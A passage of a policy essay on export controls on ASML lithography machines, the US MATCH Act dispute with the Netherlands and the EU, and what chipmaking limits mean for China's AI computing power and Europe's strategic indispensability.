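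Gomes and Okano-Heijmans thought the Netherlands could learn from the clarity of Japan's aims, which helped companies and government act together. The Dutch had traditionally left innovation to the market. In Japan, five rival companies developed an important chipmaking technique between 1976 and 1980 through a research consortium that received about half its funding from public money. Rapidus, founded in 2022 with roughly $485 million in subsidies, brings chip companies together with major buyers such as Toyota and aims to make 2 nm chips by 2027.

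The record of such planning is mixed. The chapter itself says that later attempts to repeat the 1970s consortium failed, partly for lack of private investment. ASML overtook its Japanese rivals under the Dutch approach. In the mid-1990s Canon had 45 percent of the lithography market and Nikon had 25 percent, but by 2002 ASML had half of it. Japan's example is therefore more useful for agreeing on what a country wants to protect than for creating another company like ASML.

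The authors also saw a risk, "even if very small", that Japanese investment would help Canon and Nikon to narrow the gap. Canon was developing a method that stamps circuit patterns onto the wafer instead of projecting them with light. Canon expected the method to cut manufacturing costs by 40 percent and power use by about 90 percent compared with EUV. Nearly four years later, ASML is still the only seller of EUV machines, so the authors were right to call the risk small.

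Competition nevertheless gives the two governments a reason to set the same limits. If the Netherlands blocks the export of a machine that a Japanese company can still sell, ASML loses the order and China still gets the equipment. The 2024 report suggests using the EU's digital partnerships with Japan and other Asian countries for joint risk assessments and information exchange. For lithography, this would bring in Japan, the technology holder missing from an EU coalition.

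### Washington's complaint and the MATCH Act

American officials think neither ally has done enough. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told a congressional hearing that other countries must not undermine US controls by "backfilling", or supplying what American companies are no longer allowed to. He threatened unilateral action if countries including the Netherlands and Japan did not comply, as van Gerven reported in *US pushes Netherlands, others to tighten export curbs* (2025). Van Gerven suggested that Kessler may have meant repairs and servicing in China, which the Dutch government reportedly still allowed.

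The complaint has substance, since the 2023 understanding was meant to prevent this. It applies best to equipment in which American firms compete, and less well to lithography, where there is hardly any American business for ASML to take over. But ASML's servicing helps keep Chinese factories running, whoever made their other machines.

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would turn Kessler's threat into law. Allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions before the United States enforced them itself, according to IO+. The bill would ban exports of all immersion machines to China and restrict servicing, van Gerven (2026) wrote in *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

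The servicing ban may matter more than the sales ban. IO+ reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, the share of working chips from Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months. Dassen, ASML's finance chief, estimated that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent.

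Okano-Heijmans and colleagues wrote two years before the bill, so applying their argument to it is an inference. The Dutch response has still followed their advice quite closely. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, lobbied against the bill in Washington in June 2026. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) quotes him as saying that export control works best when countries "cooperate out of conviction". On the same trip he signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on AI and chip supply chains. The Dutch had wanted to join earlier but waited until the EU was on board.

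The bill's prospects improved later in the year. In July, members of Congress moved to add three export control measures aimed at China to the annual defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Reiners argued in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (2026) that the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until November, when revelations about the smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips to China strengthened supporters of tougher controls.

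On 26 November Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far". Quell (2026), in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, also reported that the cabinet was working closely with Brussels, because the bill would affect the whole EU, and was preparing in case it passed.

Four days later Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua's summary of a Politico report. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". Sweden's support suggests that the Nordic countries are not always as accommodating to Washington as the 2024 report implied. Xinhua named no eastern member state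 among the supporters, which fits the 2024 report's account of divided interests but doesn't show that those states opposed the Dutch.

The dispute has also moved into trade policy, where the EU is stronger. The Commission cannot license the export of an ASML machine, but it runs the EU's trade policy and can propose countermeasures against American goods. The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026) indicates that it was considering doing so. The threat of countermeasures deters Washington only if member states are willing to accept the damage from a trade conflict, and their dependence on American defence makes that doubtful.

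Šefčovič's defence of the existing system was weaker. Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) reported him as saying that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". The ASML part that reached a Chinese military institute suggests otherwise. In June the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, accused ASML of letting one of its most advanced machines reach China, which the company denied. Better enforcement would give Europeans a stronger answer to the American complaint than a denial.

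It would not settle the whole disagreement. Sjoerdsma shares the American concern about military users, but Reiners argues that European governments have no interest in holding back China's AI industry as such. Reiners adds that the White House could decline to enforce the bill's toughest provisions, which would leave ASML exposed to any change of political mood or of president in Washington.

Congress had not settled the matter by early December. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A day later Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, announced a direct appeal to Congress, The Hague Insider reported in *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026). The Dutch government was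 still making its own case in Washington, even with European backing.

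## What the controls mean for competition in AI computing power

American officials designed the October 2022 controls largely to hold back Chinese AI, so Dutch licensing decisions also affect who can build AI systems and on what scale. Clingendael addresses that link most directly in *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power*, a June 2025 article by Gomes and van den Wijngaard. Okano-Heijmans did not co-write it, but Clingendael presents it as a case study connected with "Beyond LEGO", a paper on Europe's technology dependence that she published with them in April 2025.

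### From the machine to the AI model

Gomes and van den Wijngaard find choke points in the design of AI chips, the equipment for making them and their manufacture. American companies lead in design, where Nvidia had as much as 84 percent of the market, according to a December 2024 estimate. ASML has a monopoly on EUV machines and competes with Canon and Nikon only in DUV. Nvidia owns no chip factories and relies on contract manufacturers. The largest of these, TSMC of Taiwan, had about 60 percent of the contract market and made more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, according to 2022 figures.

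Nvidia sends a design to TSMC, which prints it with ASML's machines. A data centre operator then links thousands of the finished chips, and an AI developer uses them to train a model and later to run it for users. Chinese companies can design capable AI chips, but American rules can stop TSMC from accepting their orders, which leaves these companies dependent on what factories in China can make.

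The two authors conclude that progress in AI hardware "effectively depends" on ASML. This somewhat overstates the dependence, because AI chips also need high-speed memory, and better designs can get more out of the same factory. But without EUV, a factory has no efficient way to print the finest circuits.

Withholding the machine reduces both the number of AI chips a country can make and their quality. A factory's output is roughly:

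working chips = wafers processed × chips per wafer × share of chips that work

A factory without EUV has to make its finest layers through repeated DUV exposures. If a layer needs four exposures instead of one, a machine finishes a quarter as many of those layers in a day. Each extra exposure also requires more etching and cleaning, and adds another chance to misalign the pattern or leave a defect.

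Defects do more damage to AI chips than to phone chips, because AI chips are much larger. A textbook approximation shows the effect:

share of chips that work = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

A phone with a Chinese 7 nm processor is weak evidence that China can mass-produce AI chips, because larger chips are more likely to contain a fatal defect. Suppose a process leaves 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre. About 90 percent of phone chips measuring 1 cm² would work, but only 45 percent of AI chips measuring 8 cm². If the defect rate doubled, the figures would fall to 82 and 20 percent. Manufacturers can recover some of these losses by switching off damaged parts of a large chip and selling the rest.

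Chip quality suffers because larger transistors use more electricity for each calculation. A Chinese company can make up for weaker chips by using more of them and building more power stations, but the controls also limit how many chips it can get.

### Where the limit leaks

Chinese factories bought many immersion machines before the Netherlands required licences for them. De Decker and Grady (2024) credit these legal stockpiles with much of SMIC's success in making the 7 nm chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC probably made the chip using repeated exposures. Deliveries continued for months after the Dutch rules took effect, under licences that ran until January 2024. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, cites reports that ASML shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

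Factories can also improve the machines they own. *Dutch Export Controls Don't Go Far Enough on China* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a December 2025 Financial Times report that Chinese chipmakers were upgrading old ASML machines to make 7 nm chips. The Netherlands has required licences for some upgrades since April 2025, so this work may predate the rule or use parts ASML did not supply. CNAS also objects to ASML's continuing sales and servicing in China.

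In April 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, asked the State Department to press the Dutch over ASML's plan to start shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of the year. The Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026) calls the plan a major loophole.

Dutch controls do not affect finished chips that China buys abroad. Separate American rules restrict those sales, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them. Smugglers supply some of the chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China, and Chinese developers can rent computing time in foreign data centres. The Dutch government has little influence over these sales, the smuggling or the rentals.

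More efficient models need fewer chips for a given result. In January 2025 investors feared that the efficiency of the Chinese developer DeepSeek would reduce spending on advanced chips, as ECFR's *Chips on the menu* recalls. ASML's record sales since then suggest they were wrong. Efficiency helps China reach a given level of ability, but it may not close the gap with its competitors, because developers with more chips can use the same methods.

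### The evidence by late 2026

In June 2025 Gomes and van den Wijngaard called the effect of the controls "contested". They named SMIC, DeepSeek and the chip-equipment maker SiCarrier as signs of China's progress, and mentioned claims that SMIC had already made 5 nm circuits. DeepSeek is the least useful example for judging the controls on chipmaking machines, because it trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips.

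The 5 nm claim looks doubtful. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reports on a teardown of Huawei's flagship phone processor. SMIC had packed its transistors more densely than before, but the process was still in the 7 nm class and the chip was much less efficient than competing foreign chips.

SMIC is the only Chinese contract manufacturer at the 7nm level, and it cannot meet demand. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) see its limited output as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than the quality of Chinese designs. One would expect such a shortage if the controls were working, although poor yields or inexperience could also contribute.

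James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC's revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026 and its net profit nearly tripled to $479.2 million. James argues that American sanctions have given the company a captive AI market. Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, published in the state-run Global Times, reports that 90.8 percent of its third-quarter revenue came from China. But the AI-related products that SMIC singled out were specialty memory, controllers and a type of chip often used for power management, none of which need the most advanced processes. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, similarly argues that Chinese factories make good money on older chips but have not closed the gap in lithography, high-end measuring equipment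 or leading-edge production. The controls are supposed to slow these competitors, but they also partly finance them, because the profits can help pay for work on closing that gap.

China has begun to produce its own immersion lithography machines for limited commercial use, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese lithography output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. Chinese output will probably rise, but chipmakers also have to find out whether the machines run reliably for months.

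EUV is further off. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype 15-watt light source. Li (2026) puts mass production three to five years away in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*. ASML's production machines use sources of about 250 watts or more. Weaker light requires longer exposures, so a 15-watt source would take more than 16 times as long to expose a wafer, other things being equal.

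Besides a light source, an EUV machine needs extremely precise mirrors that only Zeiss makes. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable EUV machine within the next decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

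China could shorten this work if it got hold of an ASML machine. In June 2026 Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML's executives that China might already have an EUV system. NL Times' *US commerce secretary raises concerns over reports ASML machine reached China* (2026) reports that unnamed officials claimed to have evidence that ASML may have acted in bad faith, but did not produce it. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that ASML denied ever shipping an EUV system to China and said it could account for every installed machine through remote monitoring. Without published evidence, the accusation is a poor reason to conclude that the EUV ban has failed. A single machine without ASML's engineers and spare parts would make few chips, though Chinese engineers could learn a lot by taking it apart.

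Chinese AI models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. As of December 2026, the strongest public models are American, while the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. That short gap does not mean the controls on machines have failed, because Chinese developers have used foreign chips and can save computing power by training on the answers of stronger models. A shortage of chips also directly limits how many users or automated agents a company can serve, which model rankings do not measure.

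The controls have probably slowed Chinese chipmaking more than Chinese AI. The size of either effect is uncertain because nobody can observe what China would have built without the controls, and because the Dutch controls took effect alongside much broader American ones.

### Easing controls or staying aligned with Washington

Gomes and van den Wijngaard describe the argument that easing European controls could win ASML a larger share of the Chinese market, which might relieve pressure from state-supported Chinese competitors. They neither endorse nor reject this argument, but say that the EU must first decide how closely to align with Washington and Beijing. Companies may lose access to a fast-growing market if the EU stays with Washington, while looser controls would bring in revenue and raise political risk.

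Evidence from late 2026 weakens the commercial argument for easing the controls. Chinese toolmakers build too few lithography machines to take many orders from ASML yet, and ASML already has more demand elsewhere than it can meet. The longer-term hope is that easing would keep Chinese factories buying from ASML and leave domestic toolmakers short of customers. Ma quotes industry observers who call the shift to domestic suppliers irreversible whatever Washington does. A state newspaper has an interest in making foreign controls look futile, but Chinese factories have learned that a foreign government can stop a delivery, so they do have good reason to support a Chinese supplier even if the Netherlands relaxes its rules.

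Easing the controls would also add capacity where China is short of it, because each additional immersion machine could help SMIC make more 7 nm AI chips. This is a strong argument for keeping the controls if their purpose is to limit Chinese AI, but the Dutch government has never formally adopted that purpose. Its stated aims are to prevent military use, avoid dependence and preserve technological leadership, and a chip for a commercial chatbot does not clearly threaten any of them.

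### Strategic indispensability

Okano-Heijmans, Gomes and van den Wijngaard ask how Europe can avoid coercion when other countries control most of the AI supply chain. Their main answer is strategic indispensability, which means holding something that others cannot do without, so that coercing Europe would hurt them too.

The idea of indispensability comes from Japan's semiconductor strategy of June 2021. Gomes and Okano-Heijmans explain that the Japanese government paired it with strategic autonomy, which means reducing weaknesses in infrastructure and supply chains. Japan imported more than 60 percent of its chips, so the government supports autonomy by paying about 40 percent of the cost of a TSMC factory in Kumamoto. To make Japan indispensable, it looks for fields in which the country can specialise, such as sensors and power chips. Japan already makes more than half of the world's silicon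 wafers and up to 90 percent of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating needed for lithography. Indispensability also includes preventing technology leaks, since a choke point lasts only until others learn to make the product. Export controls can therefore help to preserve a choke point as well as exploit it.

*Beyond Lego* (Gomes, Okano-Heijmans and van den Wijngaard, 2025) applies this to the EU. It uses an AI chatbot to show how a digital service depends on layers of raw materials, chips, data centres, data and software, many of which Europe gets from abroad. A central recommendation, according to Clingendael's summary, is to concentrate funding where the EU already competes, especially where it can control choke points. Indispensability "implies co-dependency", which lowers the risk of coercion. IE University's *Reducing Europe's Technological Dependencies Through Strategic Indispensability*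 gives ASML as the example.

The paper also calls for public bodies to buy more from European cloud companies, which is closer to autonomy. *Securing Europe's Digital Future* (May 2025), a Center for the Governance of Change brief based on the paper, puts the American share of the world market for rented computing infrastructure at nearly 70 percent and the European share at barely 10 percent. A larger European cloud industry could protect sensitive data, but it is unlikely to become something Americans cannot do without.

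Europe's experience with chip subsidies supports the call for focus. The European Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise the EU's share of advanced chip production to 20 percent by 2030 and to stimulate €43 billion of public investment. By May 2026 the Commission had approved only €13.75 billion in state aid, and Intel had cancelled its planned flagship factory in Magdeburg, according to Bruegel's *Revamping Europe's chips strategy* (2026). Factories in Europe do not guarantee control over supply either. Nexperia made its wafers in Hamburg but packaged the chips in China, which could therefore block their export.

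### ASML as leverage

The April 2024 report by Okano-Heijmans and colleagues treats the Dutch choke point as a vulnerability, whereas "Beyond LEGO" treats choke points as protection. Both can be right if a choke point protects only countries that can withstand the pressure it attracts.

Dylan's evidence suggests that the Netherlands could not. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about the 2022 to 2024 negotiations over immersion machines. None of the Americans gave fear of Dutch retaliation as a reason for holding back. One official called the American foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table". The rule covers goods that foreign companies make with American technology, and Washington could have used it to act alone from the start.

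ASML is vulnerable to that rule because it relies on American technology. It makes EUV machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy, and its subsidiary Cymer builds their light source in San Diego. If the Netherlands withheld machines from American customers, Washington could withhold the parts ASML needs to build them. It could also extend the dispute to finance or defence, where Europe depends on American protection.

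Some of Dylan's evidence suggests that the Dutch did have leverage. The United States restricted its own equipment companies first, and a senior official publicly called this a "down payment" to win over allies. Dylan replies that Washington expected those controls to work anyway and that the two governments had agreed the timetable for the Dutch rules in advance. Former officials may also prefer to remember their restraint as a choice. But they never mention retaliation in their accounts, and that is hard to reconcile with strong Dutch leverage.

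Casteels adds a more recent case from June 2026, when Washington made Anthropic, an American AI developer, withdraw its strongest models from users abroad. Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks, and ASML's monopoly did not prevent this.

Bruegel gives the best reply because it does not rely on retaliation alone. It also argues that American lithography controls need Dutch cooperation, and that countries relying on European products gain an interest in keeping Europe stable and supplied. Dylan's interviews weaken the argument from retaliation more than the argument from cooperation. CER (2024) reports an American fear that European companies would remove American technology from their products if Washington coerced them. Some of Dylan's interviewees shared that concern, although the Biden administration's commitment to alliances mattered more. Replacing the American parts of an EUV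 machine would take many years, so the fear gives Washington a reason to consult the Dutch but does not give them a veto.

Mutual dependence should grow with demand for AI. ASML makes about 70 EUV machines a year, and American chip designers need their manufacturers to receive them. Washington therefore has good reason to avoid damaging ASML's ability to produce. It has much less reason to spare ASML's sales in China, the subject of its dispute with the Netherlands, because the United States can block those sales and still receive its own machines.

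European backing would make it easier for the Netherlands to withstand American escalation in that dispute. Under Bruegel's proposal, national governments would still decide on licences but would have to share information and consult each other, and the Commission could give opinions on cross-border cases. Europe would still depend on the United States militarily, however, and ASML's machines would still contain American parts.

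A new European choke point that relied on American components would bring in revenue and could strengthen Europe's position towards China, but the US government could control its exports much as it can control ASML's. When the EU chooses projects under "Beyond LEGO", it should therefore consider how much of each product would fall under American law, as well as whether Europe can lead in it.
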